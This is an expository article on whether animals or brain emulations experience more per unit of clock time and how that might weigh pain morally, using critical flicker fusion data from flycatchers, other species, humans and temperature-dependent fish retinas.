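# Subjective rate of experience, flicker fusion frequency and simulation clock speed

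## Rate of experience and moral weight: terms and questions

The subjective rate of experience is how much experience a creature supposedly has in a given amount of clock time. Some philosophers and animal-welfare researchers suspect that the rate differs between kinds of minds, and that an hour of pain is worse for a creature that experiences more in that hour. They look for evidence in the speed of animals' senses, above all in the critical flicker fusion frequency (CFF), the flash rate in hertz above which a flickering light looks steady. They also apply the idea to whole-brain emulations, or uploads, which are computer simulations detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. No emulation of a human brain exists, but one could in principle run much faster than the brain it copied.

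### Von Baer's month-long lives

The idea goes back at least to the Baltic German embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer. In a lecture reprinted in his collected speeches, *Reden* (1864), he argued that people can measure time only by something in themselves. His basic unit was the time a person needs to become conscious of a sense impression. He put it at about a sixth of a second, or a tenth at the least, which gives a human six to ten "life-moments" a second. He then compared species by their pulse. A rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a human's and a cow's almost twice as slowly, so he inferred that a rabbit lives through considerably more than a cow in the same time. He based this inference on pulse alone and had no measurements of what rabbits perceive.

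Von Baer based his thought experiment on this unit. He imagined a human life of 80 years cut to a thousandth, or 29 days. The pulse speeds up a thousandfold and the person still takes in six to ten impressions between heartbeats, so the inner life loses nothing. This person can follow a passing bullet with his eyes, knows of winter only from old books, and, when the moon wanes, concludes that it has gone for good. Von Baer then cut the life by another factor of a thousand, to about 40 minutes. Grass and flowers now seem unchangeable, and an old philosopher born at six on a summer evening warns his grandchildren that the sun is sinking and the world will end in cold.

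He also imagined the reverse, with every process in us running a thousand times slower. We would live 80,000 years, and a year would feel like eight and three-quarter hours. We would watch plants shoot up and wither, and the sun would cross the sky in about a minute with a fiery tail behind it. If we were slowed by another factor of a thousand, a year would hold only 189 impressions, too few to tell day from night.

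Von Baer concluded that things look permanent to us because our inborn measure of time is so short, and that a longer measure would bring our view closer to the truth, which is that everything is always developing. He asked how the world would look to people who lived 29 days, but he did not ask how much a toothache would count in such a life. He did stipulate that the short life holds as much experience as the long one, and the modern argument about welfare starts from that stipulation.

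*Time-plans of the organisms* (Magnus, 2011) describes how the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) applied von Baer's concept of moments to real animals. Uexküll held that species experience different numbers of moments in the same span of time. In his view, an animal that experiences more moments than we do perceives the world as moving more slowly, while a snail, whose moments are longer, perceives movements as faster. His colleague Gerhard Brecher put the human moment at 1/18 of a second for hearing, sight and touch. Researchers still dispute whether experience comes in discrete moments.

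### Four meanings of "how long"

Talk of time seeming slow or fast mixes up several things that can vary separately.

Objective duration is how long something lasts by a clock that travels with the subject. An egg that boils for six minutes by the kitchen timer has an objective duration of six minutes, however long it seems to the cook. The clock must travel with the subject because, under relativity, clocks in relative motion can show different durations. Speeding a creature up in a rocket would not change its experience of time.

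Judged duration is how long the subject believes or reports that something lasted. For example, someone may believe that a phone call took twenty minutes when it took thirty-five. Andreas Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) argues that such a belief does not determine how bad a pain was. If a woman is in pain for six minutes but always believes, before, during and afterwards, that it lasts no more than five, her mistake does not make her any better off.

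Felt duration is how long something seems to last as the subject experiences it, as distinct from any belief about its length. A dull lecture drags even for a listener who knows how many minutes remain. The evidence that felt and judged duration are distinct is decent but limited, because most psychological research on time perception studies judgments. Mogensen cites experiments by Droit-Volet and Wearden in which people's reports of time passing slowly or quickly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasted, for tones of up to half a minute, though a relation did appear for longer durations. He also cites a warning from Wearden and colleagues that some reports of "fast time" may involve no feeling at all, because a person may notice that it is later than she thought and infer that time must have passed quickly.

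Temporal resolution is how finely a sense can separate events in time. A sparkler whirled in the dark looks like a ring of light because the eye cannot separate one position of the spark from the next. Von Baer made the same point with a glowing coal. CFF is a measure of temporal resolution in vision. Nothing in these definitions implies that time feels longer to someone with higher temporal resolution. One viewer may detect a faster flicker than another, and a film may still seem equally long to both.

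A lecture that drags is an awkward example of a change in the rate of experience. A 2020 report by Jason Schukraft for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tries to compare the moral value of different species, classes boredom as an illusory change in the experience of time. On a day that crawls, people do not appear to move in slow motion and a favourite song keeps its tempo. According to the report, only a real change in the number of subjective moments per unit of clock time, which it calls veridical, makes a pain worse or a pleasure better. The distinction seems sensible, but the report suggests telling the two kinds of change apart by asking whether the effect is morally relevant to the event. That test is circular for anyone trying to find out whether the rate of experience is morally relevant.

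### The proposal as a formula

A valenced experience is one that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Moral weight can mean either how much a creature's welfare counts or how much welfare it can have, relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities separates capacity for welfare, which is how well or badly a creature's life can go, from moral status, which is a further weight one might put on its gains and losses. The rate of experience bears on welfare, both how much a creature can suffer or enjoy and how much it does in a given hour.

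The report treats the quality of an experience as the product of its valence, its phenomenal intensity (how strong it feels) and the subjective rate of experience. For a pain the valence is always negative, so one can drop it and speak of badness. Adding the length of the episode gives

badness of a pain = intensity × objective duration × r

where r is the creature's rate of experience divided by that of a typical human. A human has r = 1.

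If a creature with r = 2.4 is in pain for ten minutes by the clock, that counts as 10 × 2.4 = 24 human minutes of pain at the same intensity. At an intensity of 5 on some scale, ten minutes of pain come to 50 units for a human and 120 for the creature. The ratio of 2.4 is roughly the CFF of the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, divided by that of a human (146 and about 60 hertz).

Intensity and rate may both vary during an episode, and then the multiplication becomes an integral. Lee (2013), in the draft *Subjective Duration*, begins with the natural view that the amount of pain is its momentary intensity added up over objective time. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin used a measure of this kind in economics. Lee then suggests that, on reflection, most people would rather add it up over subjective time. If subjective time s runs at the rate r, so that ds = r dt, the two sums differ only by the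 factor r:

badness = ∫ intensity(t) × r(t) dt

His example is a choice between two hours of equally intense pain. Before one of them, somebody doubles the speed of all your neural processing, and you know that this hour will be subjectively just like two ordinary ones. The common-sense choice is the other hour. The example is persuasive mostly because he stipulates that the faster hour will be just like two. Someone who doubts that faster processing means more pain will dispute that stipulation before considering the choice.

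The ratio r is separate from intensity. A sting may hurt one creature more strongly than another, or hurt it equally strongly over more subjective time. Doubling either has the same effect on the formula's total, but the two need different evidence. A fast creature with faint pains can have a lower total than a slow one with strong pains. For example, at r = 2.4 and a quarter of the human intensity, ten minutes count as six. Fear and attention can make a pain worse, and Mogensen thinks it plausible that they do so by raising its intensity. If the intensity estimate already includes that effect, including it in r as well would count it twice.

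The ratio r also doesn't include the probability that the creature is conscious. A high-speed camera can record a fly's hunt that the human eye can hardly follow, but nobody infers from this that the camera feels anything. The ratio is a measure of how much experience there is per minute if there is any, so an observer who is unsure has to multiply by the probability of consciousness separately. If she gives a one-in-four chance that the creature in the example is conscious, its 24 minutes become an expected 6. Better evidence of fast vision would raise her estimate of r, if vision is a guide to r, but would not change the one-in-four probability.

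### What the formula assumes

The multiplication is easy, and all the difficulty lies in whether there is a suitable number to multiply by. Four assumptions have to hold.

- There is a rate. Experience must come in amounts per second, whether as discrete moments or as a continuous flow that can run faster or slower. Lee denies that a stretch of experience has a felt length of its own. It has only the length that it seems, in retrospect, to have had. Part of his case is an experiment by Pariyadath and Eagleman. An unexpected sound in a series seems to last longer than the others, yet it does not make a light that is flickering at the same time appear to flicker more slowly, as it should if one clock governed the whole stream. The result tells against explaining such illusions by a general stretching of experience. It is weaker evidence against lasting differences between species, since a momentary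 trick of hearing could have a local cause in a mind that also had an overall pace.

- Somebody can measure the rate. Rethink Priorities concedes that direct measurement is impossible, because the rate is a feature of inner experience, and proposes to infer it as one infers that an animal feels pain. The report identifies 13 relevant metrics, drawn from neurology, reaction times and the windows within which the senses merge events. From these it estimates that animals differ in their characteristic rates by no more than two orders of magnitude, with humans about midway. It puts the chance that morally relevant differences between species exist at all at about 70%, which leaves a good deal of room for r = 1 across the board. And there may be no single limit to read off. The report itself notes that a video camera has one frame rate while human vision has several temporal limits.

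- The rate is comparable across minds. To a hummingbird, as to a human, its own normal pace presumably seems neither fast nor slow, so one cannot define the difference by how time seems to each. Mogensen's remedy is to find the psychological variables whose changes make time feel slow or fast within one person, and then to ask whether the normal values of those variables differ between kinds of minds. This gives the comparison a meaning, though perhaps more than one. He thinks that the speed of thought may explain why time seems to slow down in an emergency, while the acuity of perception is the relevant variable when one compares species. A creature could then be fast in one respect and ordinary in the other, with no fact about which respect gives its r.

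- The rate matters morally, and in proportion. In favour, Mogensen grants that welfare is naturally something to assess from the subject's own point of view, which makes duration as she lives it look like the right measure. He goes on to reject the inference, on the ground that the best accounts of what felt duration consists in make it look irrelevant to how bad a pain is. Proportion is a further step. A person could hold that a faster rate makes pain somewhat worse and still deny that twice the rate makes it twice as bad, and the formula would then overstate the badness wherever r is large.

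### Two candidates for r

For animals, the practical question is whether CFF or a similar measure can supply r. CFF is attractive because researchers can measure it in species that cannot report anything. But it describes only one sense, whereas r must cover all of experience, including pain. Inferring r from CFF therefore assumes that animals with faster vision also have faster experience overall, a biological claim that evidence could support or undermine.

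The number is far easier to get for an emulation. The speed factor is simulated time divided by the clock time the simulation takes, so a program with a factor of 1,000 runs 1,000 simulated seconds in one second. At that speed an 80-year life takes about 29 days, so an engineer might one day run von Baer's month-long human on a computer. Mogensen, citing Hanson, notes that electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons, so differences in speed could go far beyond two orders of magnitude. Perception, thought and memory would also speed up together, which removes the worry about relying on a single sense. The remaining question is whether the speed factor is r, that is, whether a simulated brain that goes through an hour of agony in 3.6 seconds has suffered for an hour or for 3.6 seconds.

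## The pied flycatcher: how flicker fusion is measured

The ratio of 2.4 in the pain formula's worked example comes from an experiment on the pied flycatcher, a bird that weighs about 15 grams and catches insects in flight. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016) tested how finely small birds can see events in time. They did not claim that a second feels longer to a flycatcher. Using their number as a rate of experience requires knowing what it measures and how much it would change with another method of measurement.

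### Why a fast flicker looks steady

Flicker disappears because the cells of the eye respond slowly. When a light-sensitive cell absorbs a photon, its electrical response rises and then dies away. Donner (2021), in *Temporal vision*, reviews recordings from monkey cones, the cells used for daylight vision, in which the response took about 35 to 60 milliseconds to peak in darkness. If a second flash arrives before the response to the first has died away, the two responses overlap. The faster the flashes come, the more the responses overlap, until the cell's output is nearly steady, with only a small ripple.

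The ripple gets smaller as the frequency rises, but without noise it would never vanish, and there would be no CFF. Real nerve cells are noisy, so above some frequency the viewer can no longer pick the ripple out of the noise, and the light looks the same as a steady light of equal average brightness. That frequency is the CFF, so it depends on the amount of noise as well as on how quickly the cells respond.

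The common comparison between flicker fusion frequency and a camera's frame rate is loose, because an eye has no shutter. Donner warns that treating the period over which the eye adds up light as a sharp interval has only limited validity and can mislead. Boström and colleagues use the frame-rate comparison themselves. They filmed two bluebottle flies chasing each other and plotted the flight paths at 40 frames a second to represent human vision, and at 120 to represent a pied flycatcher's vision in fairly bright light. The second plot has far more detail.

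### Training a bird to choose

Nobody can ask a bird whether a lamp is flickering, so the experimenters make its food depend on the answer. Boström and colleagues caught wild blue tits, collared flycatchers and pied flycatchers in Sweden, kept each bird for at most 14 days and then released it. With the flycatchers they went through these steps:

1. The bird goes without food for an hour. It then sits in its cage on a perch 49 cm from two lamps, each with a feeder below it.
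2. One lamp flickers at 40 Hz and the other looks constant. The bird gets a mealworm for approaching the correct lamp. For some birds the correct lamp is the flickering one and for others it is the constant one.
3. The experimenters raise the flicker in steps of 20 Hz for as long as the bird keeps choosing correctly. Four correct choices out of five count as success.
4. When the bird fails, they lower the frequency and climb again in steps of 5 Hz and then 1 Hz, until they find the highest frequency at which it succeeds.
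5. They repeat the test at up to five brightness levels, from 160 to 3,500 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), in random order.

The blue tits looked for a piece of peanut under a paper cover instead, and each was tested at only one brightness. The experimenters had to reward them for choosing the constant lamp, because the birds were so reluctant to approach a lamp flickering at 50 Hz that there was no time to train them to choose it. That reluctance matters for welfare whether or not the birds experience time differently from us. If flickering lamps distress a bird, its high temporal resolution exposes it to a harm that humans under the same lamps would not notice.

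All three species did best at 1,500 cd/m², about six times the brightness of an ordinary computer display. Three blue tits averaged 130 Hz, with a maximum of 131. Seven collared flycatchers averaged 128 Hz, with a maximum of 141. Eight pied flycatchers averaged 138 Hz, with a maximum of 146.

So 146 Hz is the score of one bird in the best light. A bird that guesses also has a 6 in 32 chance, or about 19%, of passing the test by choosing correctly at least four times out of five. A lucky pass late in the test adds only a few hertz, but the highest score in a group tends to come from a lucky bird. Scores can also be too low, since a bird may see the flicker and still choose badly because it is frightened or no longer hungry. The average of 138 Hz is the better estimate for the species, and it lowers the ratio to humans from 2.4 to 2.3.

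### Recording from the eye

The other main method is the electroretinogram (ERG), which needs no training. In the version *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* describes, a wire touches the surface of the animal's eye and picks up its electrical response to flashes of light. At a low frequency, the voltage rises and falls with each flash. As the experimenter raises the frequency, the swings get smaller, and the CFF is the frequency at which they can no longer be distinguished from the noise.

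Researchers have to choose where that point is. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders*, for example, defines the limit as the frequency at which the response had dropped to 5% of its reference level. A different cut-off would have given a different limit.

An ERG usually gives a higher value than a behavioural test on the same species. It measures the retina's response and, as Boström and colleagues point out, leaves out the later stage at which nerve cells add up signals over time. That stage smooths the ripple further, so some flicker present in the retina's response never affects what the animal does. In pigeons, for example, an old ERG experiment by Dodt and Wirth recorded retinal responses to flicker up to about 140 Hz, while a behavioural study found a limit of about 75 Hz. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

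Donner describes a similar gap in people. In ERG recordings, the human cone response peaks at 15 to 20 milliseconds, whereas the response inferred from what people can see in the dark peaks at about 125 milliseconds. But he also cites a recent macaque study that used stimuli better suited to the later nerve cells and found little loss between the cones and perception. How much the later stages smooth the signal may therefore depend on what the animal is looking at.

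A signal that gets past the eye may still not be seen. Herrmann exposed ten people to flickering light and recorded the electrical activity of their brains from the scalp. *A deep learning based cognitive model*, which reviews the experiment, reports that their brains followed the flicker up to 90 Hz even when they were not conscious of any flicker. An ERG, recorded at the eye, is even further from conscious sight. It gives only an upper limit, because an animal cannot act on a visual signal that its eye does not resolve, and the animal's actual limit may be well below it.

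This biases estimates of moral weight. If the animal's figure comes from an ERG and the human figure from asking people what they see, the ratio r is likely to be too high. Most animal figures do come from electrical recordings. Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues (2022) kept 200 CFF values for 156 species in their literature review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, and 153 of those values were electrical.

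Yet they found no significant difference between the two methods across species, which seems to contradict the pigeon example. They probably found none because researchers mostly used the two methods on different animals, and the animals vary enough to hide a difference between the methods. An earlier comparison of 34 species estimated the effect of using an ERG at −0.5 Hz with a standard error of 5.1 Hz, which is consistent with an effect anywhere from −10 to +9 Hz.

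### More light, higher values

A light that flickers visibly when it is bright may look steady when it is dim. Over a wide range, the flicker limit rises in proportion to the logarithm of the light's intensity L:

flicker limit = a log L + b

This is the Ferry–Porter law, whose constants a and b depend on the viewer and the set-up. The law follows roughly from the fact that the cells respond faster in brighter light, so their responses to successive flashes overlap less. Donner reports that the time over which the centre of the human retina adds up light falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in intensity.

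His line for one human data set, with logarithms to base 10, has a = 16.8 and b = 10.5. On his intensity scale, a light of 100 gives 16.8 × 2 + 10.5 = 44.1 Hz, and a light of 1,000 gives 16.8 × 3 + 10.5 = 60.9 Hz. Doubling the light adds about 5 Hz. The slope also depends on where in the visual field the light falls, and careful experiments have found slopes from 10 to 30 Hz per tenfold increase in light.

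Suppose one laboratory tests people at an intensity of 100 and another at 1,000, and both divide the pied flycatcher's average of 138 Hz by their result. The first gets r = 3.1 and the second r = 2.3, although the people and the birds are the same.

Because the flicker limit depends on brightness, researchers raise the brightness until the limit stops rising and call the highest value the CFF. Lafitte and colleagues explain that the limit at any other brightness is, strictly speaking, only a flicker fusion frequency. The flycatchers reached their maximum at 1,500 cd/m² and did no better at 3,500. A published CFF therefore describes an animal's performance in the best light, which it never reaches in dim light.

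Many published values are not true maxima either, because some experimenters used only one brightness and some had equipment that could not flicker fast enough. Lafitte and colleagues found that the better-designed studies gave significantly higher values than the middling ones. *The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited* (Boström, Haller and colleagues, 2016) reports a retest of the species in brighter light. Three birds reached 82 Hz and one reached 93 Hz, compared with the older value of 74.7 Hz. Underestimating the maximum makes r too low for a species that nobody has studied carefully, whereas relying on an ERG makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

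### Comparing species

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected CFFs for the 34 vertebrate species mentioned above and asked whether small animals with fast metabolisms have finer temporal resolution. They expected this because a small, agile animal can act on rapidly updated information, while a heavy one cannot turn fast enough to benefit.

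Two squirrels resemble each other partly because they inherited similar eyes from a common ancestor, so they do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Healy and colleagues therefore used a phylogenetic regression, which fits a line through the species while allowing for how closely related they are. A parameter called lambda measures how much the family tree matters. It is 0 if relatives are no more alike than chance would make them, once the other variables are in the equation, and 1 if they are as alike as one would expect from traits drifting at random down the tree. The estimate was 0, so relatedness made hardly any difference to the result. The best model was

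CFF = 118.6 − 0.0002 × M + 13.2 × log₁₀ q − 41.1 (for species that live in dim light)

where M is body mass in grams and q is the resting metabolic rate in watts per gram. It accounted for 79% of the variation in CFF.

Body mass has a small effect. Each extra 10 kg lowers the CFF by 2 Hz, so the 67 kg difference between a mouse and a human lowers it by about 13 Hz. A metabolic rate ten times higher raises it by 13 Hz. Light has by far the largest effect, with species active at night or in murky water scoring 41 Hz lower. For a human, the equation gives 118.6 − 13.4 − 38.7 = 66.5 Hz, close to the 60 Hz in the data. For a pied flycatcher, it gives 95 Hz, but the birds' measured average is 45% higher.

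A few very heavy animals probably account for much of the mass effect. The data include sea turtles of 128 to 354 kg, and the equation uses mass in untransformed grams, so the heaviest animals influence the fitted line much more than small ones do. Lafitte and colleagues found no significant effect of body size in their analysis of 79 values, but they sorted the animals into only five size classes. They confirmed that animals from dim habitats have lower values.

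The table shows some of the values that Healy and colleagues collected, plus one for the pied flycatcher from Boström and colleagues. The fourth column shows whether Healy and colleagues judged that the original study reliably measured the maximum. They judged that 20 of their 34 values came from studies that did not.

| Species | CFF (Hz) | Method | Reliable maximum? | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
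| European eel | 14 | Behaviour | No | 0.2 |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | ERG | No | 0.25 |
| Tokay gecko | 20 | ERG | No | 0.3 |
| Rainbow trout | 27 | Behaviour | No | 0.45 |
| Brown rat | 39 | ERG | Yes | 0.65 |
| Cat | 55 | ERG | No | 0.9 |
| Human | 60 | Behaviour | Yes | 1 |
| American red squirrel | 60 | ERG | Yes | 1 |
| Goldfish | 67 | ERG | Yes | 1.1 |
| Dog | 80 | Behaviour | No | 1.3 |
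| Yellowfin tuna | 80 | ERG | No | 1.3 |
| Chicken | 87 | Behaviour | Yes | 1.45 |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 | Behaviour | Yes | 1.6 |
| Pigeon | 100 | ERG | No | 1.7 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | ERG | Yes | 2 |
| Pied flycatcher (best bird) | 146 | Behaviour | Five light levels tested | 2.4 |

The ground squirrel's CFF is eight times the leatherback turtle's. If CFF determined r, ten minutes of pain at the same intensity would count as two and a half human minutes for the turtle and twenty for the squirrel. But both animals' values come from ERGs, while the human value comes from people's reports, and the turtle's value may be well below its real maximum.

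The two squirrels are the hardest pair to explain. Both weigh about 215 grams, both are active by day, and both values come from ERGs in the same original study. The equation predicts 86 Hz for the ground squirrel and 90 Hz for the red squirrel, but the measured values are 120 Hz and 60 Hz. *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, another report from Rethink Priorities, notes that seemingly similar animals sometimes have very different thresholds. The two squirrels could differ in how much they experience per minute, but a difference in their eyes alone would produce the same figures. By contrast, three *Anolis* lizards that live in deep shade, partial shade and full sun have nearly the same CFF by ERG, although one would expect it to differ between such different habitats.

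The pattern is clearer across larger groups. Lafitte and colleagues found averages of 151 Hz for insects, 89 for birds, 52 for ray-finned fish, 45 for reptiles and 42 for mammals. Sharks and rays averaged 27 Hz, as did crabs and their relatives. If these were rates of experience, a minute of pain in an average insect would count for 3.6 times as much as a minute of equally intense pain in an average mammal, provided the insect feels pain.

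The extremes are even further apart. A giant land snail's limit is 0.57 Hz, which would make ten minutes of its pain equivalent to about six seconds of a human's. The highest value, between 300 and 500 Hz, belongs to a beetle, but it comes from a heat-sensing pit organ rather than an eye, and the people who measured it did not consider it accurate. The two values differ more than 500-fold, beyond the hundredfold range that Rethink Priorities thinks plausible for differences in the rate of experience. Either that range is too narrow or CFF is a poor guide to the rate at the extremes.

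The largest comparison so far covers 237 species. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), a press release about a paper in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, reports that flying animals have CFFs about twice as high as those of non-flying animals. Predators that chase fast prey also have higher CFFs than species whose food is still or slow-moving. In water, smaller and more manoeuvrable species tend to have faster vision. These results suggest that fast vision evolves where an animal needs it, since rapid nerve signalling uses energy. The press release also claims that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds", but the only evidence for this is flicker thresholds.

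### One species, several numbers

A table with one value per species also leaves out the variation within each species. In *The speed of sight* (2024), Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues tested 88 healthy people aged 18 to 35, who looked at a small lamp through a dark tube. In the first test, each person turned a dial to raise the flash frequency until the flashing disappeared. In the second, they lowered it from 65 Hz until the flashing came back. The experimenters then showed 50 flashes in random order at frequencies near that person's limit, and set the threshold at the frequency where the person saw flicker 80% of the time.

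Thresholds on this last test ranged from 34 to 61 Hz and averaged just under 50 Hz. The variation mostly reflected real differences between people. 49 of the 88 participants came back for two more sessions, and about 80% of the variance in their results was between individuals. In one of the other tests, one participant could still see the lamp flashing at 65 Hz.

If r were proportional to CFF, the person at 61 Hz would suffer 1.8 times as much from the same toothache as the person at 34 Hz. Few people would accept that, and no one proposes to weight patients' pain by their CFF. A defender of the measure can reasonably reply that such differences come from the anatomy of the visual cortex or from how cautiously someone decides that a light is steady, two possible causes that Haarlem and colleagues suggest. But differences between species may have similar causes. The defender would have to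 explain why a gap between two students reflects only their vision while a similar gap between a human and a macaque reflects a difference in experience.

The spread also affects the flycatcher's ratio. Dividing the birds' average by the average of these 88 people gives 2.8. Boström and colleagues give a human range of about 50 to 100 Hz, depending on the size of the light, and dividing the birds' average by 100 Hz instead gives 1.4. Ten minutes of a flycatcher's pain could therefore count as 28 or 14 minutes of equally intense human pain, depending on the human figure used.

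Testing both species on the same equipment removes only some of this arbitrariness. *Symmetry recognition by pigeons* includes such a comparison, in which four pigeons and three people looked at lamps of different colours. The pigeons' limit was 1.3 times the human one in red light, 1.7 times in green and 2.1 times in blue. The ratio therefore depends on the colour of the light, and the idea of a rate of experience gives us no reason to choose one colour over another.

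Some animals even have different limits in different eyes or eye regions. *Spectral sensitivity and temporal resolution of the sexually dimorphic compound eyes* reports about 149 Hz for the upper eye region of male mayflies and 104 Hz for the lower. One of the crab spiders had a limit just above 10 Hz in one pair of eyes and about 25 Hz in another, a ratio nearly as large as the one between flycatchers and humans. If a spider has one stream of experience with one rate, the limit in at least one pair of its eyes must be a poor measure of that rate.

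People can also see flicker far above 60 Hz on some displays. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, projected a flickering patch onto a white wall and had ten viewers adjust the steady light around it until the flicker was just noticeable. When the whole patch flashed between bright and black, the flicker disappeared at about 65 Hz, as textbooks predict. They then made the left half bright and the right half black, and swapped the halves at each flash. With this pattern, all the viewers saw flicker above 200 Hz, and the median viewer saw it up to about 500 Hz. *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* reports that people saw flicker in outlined letters up to 250 Hz, though small solid squares on the same equipment looked steady at just under 50 Hz.

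Davis and colleagues think rapid eye movements are the cause. When the eye jumps, successive flashes of the edge land on different parts of the retina, so a change over time becomes a pattern in space. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* gives the same explanation for the repeated images people see when they glance across a rapidly flickering light. Blurring the edge made two of Davis's viewers less sensitive, as the explanation predicts. If it is right, the 500 Hz result does not show that any part of the retina can separate events two milliseconds apart, or that human experience speeds up eightfold while watching a projector.

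Given this result, CFF has to be defined for an evenly lit patch to keep the human figure at 60 Hz. If it were defined as the highest frequency at which somebody can distinguish a flickering display from a steady one, the human figure would be about 500 Hz, and the ratio of the pied flycatcher's CFF to the human one would fall to 0.3. Boström and colleagues' birds could move their heads and eyes, and the lamps shone out of tubes 18 mm wide and were brighter than their surroundings, so some of the flicker the birds detected could have come from the edges of the lamps. However, the people whom Haarlem and colleagues tested also looked at a small bright lamp, and they averaged only 50 Hz.

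## The swordfish: temperature and bodily state

Mammals and birds keep their eyes at a nearly constant temperature, so the weather hardly affects a flycatcher's flicker threshold. Most fish are as warm as the water around them, so the same fish may resolve a fast flicker at the surface and miss it in the cold water below. The swordfish is an in-between case because it has an organ in its head that produces heat. It follows squid from shallow water at night to deep water by day.

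### Retinas on board ship

Fritsches, Brill and Warrant (2005), in *Warm eyes provide superior vision in swordfishes*, investigated the function of the swordfish's heater. The heater is a modified eye muscle that produces heat instead of movement, and it keeps the eyes and brain up to 10 to 15 °C warmer than the sea. According to the University of Queensland's *Warm eyes give deep sea predators super vision* (2005), swordfish hunt several hundred metres down, in water as cold as 3 °C.

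A swordfish weighs roughly 70 to 320 kg, and Brill described the live ones as "too big and angry" to work with. The team therefore caught and killed swordfish at sea and removed their retinas, which survive for a few hours in a special solution. They then recorded the retinas' electrical response to flashes at different temperatures. Live Science's *Fish Eyes Adjust Shutter Speed to Track Prey* reports results of about 2 Hz at 6 °C and 40 Hz at 21 °C.

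Fritsches and colleagues conclude that, depending on depth, the swordfish's temporal resolution can be more than ten times that of a fish whose eyes are as cold as the water. This is an estimate, because nobody has tested what a swimming swordfish can see. Depth matters partly because there is less light further down. Brill suggested that at 900 metres a swordfish might be better off with slow eyes, which collect light for longer but blur moving objects. He and his colleagues did not know whether the fish can control the heating of its eyes.

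The swordfish's flicker fusion frequencies were measured in isolated retinas, which presumably experience nothing without a brain, so they can at most be evidence about the experience of the fish the retinas came from. If flicker fusion frequency did give the rate of experience r, with the human value at 60 Hz, a swordfish would have r = 0.67 with its eyes at 21 °C and r = 0.03 with its eyes at 6 °C. Ten minutes of pain would then count as 6 minutes 40 seconds at the higher temperature and 20 seconds at the lower one.

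### Q10

Biologists describe the effect of temperature on a process by its Q10, the factor by which its rate changes when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If the rate is R₁ at temperature T₁ and R₂ at a higher temperature T₂, then

Q10 = (R₂ / R₁)^(10 / (T₂ − T₁))

Q10 is the factor by which a rate changes when the temperature rises by 10 °C, so a Q10 of 2 means that the rate doubles with every 10 °C of warming. The swordfish retina's flicker fusion limit rose 20-fold over 15 °C, so its Q10 is 20^(10/15), or about 7.4.

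The Q10 can also predict the limit at an untested temperature. If a swordfish in water at 6 °C keeps its eyes 10 degrees warmer, at 16 °C, the predicted limit is 2 × 7.4, or about 15 Hz. This assumes that the Q10 is the same over the whole range. The prediction does not depend much on the rough value of 2 Hz. If the true limit at 6 °C were 3 Hz, the Q10 would be 5.6 and the prediction 17 Hz.

A Q10 of 7.4 is very steep. Donner reports that the light-sensitive cells of frogs and toads respond two to three times faster for each 10 degrees of warming, and that those of mammals become about four times slower when cooled by 10 degrees from body temperature. With a Q10 of 3, a retina that reached 40 Hz at 21 °C would still reach about 8 Hz at 6 °C, but the swordfish retina reached only 2 Hz. One likely reason is that the flicker limit depends on the response's size relative to the noise as well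 as its speed, and temperature affects both. If so, the swordfish retina did not become 20 times slower when its flicker limit fell 20-fold. Donner warns that one cannot automatically convert a CFF into the speed of the cells behind it.

### Lampreys, flies and deep-sea animals

Warrington, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Retinal temporal resolution and contrast sensitivity in the parasitic lamprey Mordacia mordax*, compared two lampreys that live in the same Australian rivers. Lampreys are ectotherms, meaning that their body temperature follows their surroundings. As an adult, *M. mordax* feeds on other fish, while *M. praecox*, which evolved from it, does not feed. They removed the animals' eyes, laid an electrode on each retina and recorded its response to flicker at different temperatures and brightnesses. The table gives the highest flicker limits they found, next to the swordfish's,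 with a Q10 calculated from each pair.

| Animal | Colder | Warmer | Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swordfish | 2 Hz at 6 °C | 40 Hz at 21 °C | 7.4 |
| Lamprey *M. praecox* | 15.1 Hz at 9 °C | 31.1 Hz at 24 °C | 1.6 |
| Lamprey *M. mordax* | 21.8 Hz at 9 °C | 36.9 Hz at 24 °C | 1.4 |

The rivers range from about 6 to 30 °C over the year. Extrapolating the *M. praecox* figures to those extremes gives 13 Hz in the coldest water and 42 Hz in the warmest, a threefold difference within one species. The gap between the two lampreys also varies with temperature, with the limit for *M. mordax* 44% higher than that for *M. praecox* at 9 °C but only 19% higher at 24 °C. The exact percentages mean little because the samples were only five animals of one species and three of the other.

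In insects, the effect of temperature on photoreceptors depends on whether they have adapted to light. Donner gives the photoreceptors of one blowfly species a Q10 of about 3.0 in darkness and 1.9 once they have adapted to light. At 34 °C, the light-adapted cells peak about 5 milliseconds after a flash, the fastest response recorded in any species. With a Q10 of 1.9, the same cells would take about 9.5 milliseconds at 24 °C. Like swordfish, blowflies warm the tissues in their heads.

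Deep-sea records show how much the flicker fusion limit can depend on temperature. Landgren, Fritsches and colleagues (2014), in *The visual ecology of a deep-sea fish, the escolar Lepidocybium flavobrunneum*, studied a large predator that spends its days in the cold below 200 metres and its nights in warm surface water. Its limit is only about 9 Hz at 23 °C, and lower still in the cold. An isopod crustacean tested at 7 °C had a limit of 4 Hz, which was claimed as the lowest in any species. Donner points out that a toad's rods, the cells it uses in dim light, would reach only about 2 Hz if their value were corrected to the same temperature. He also describes a comparison of five shark species at room temperature, in which two tropical species that stay near the surface reached about 40 Hz and three that forage much deeper reached about 30 Hz. The gap is probably wider in the sea, since the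 deep water is colder than the laboratory.

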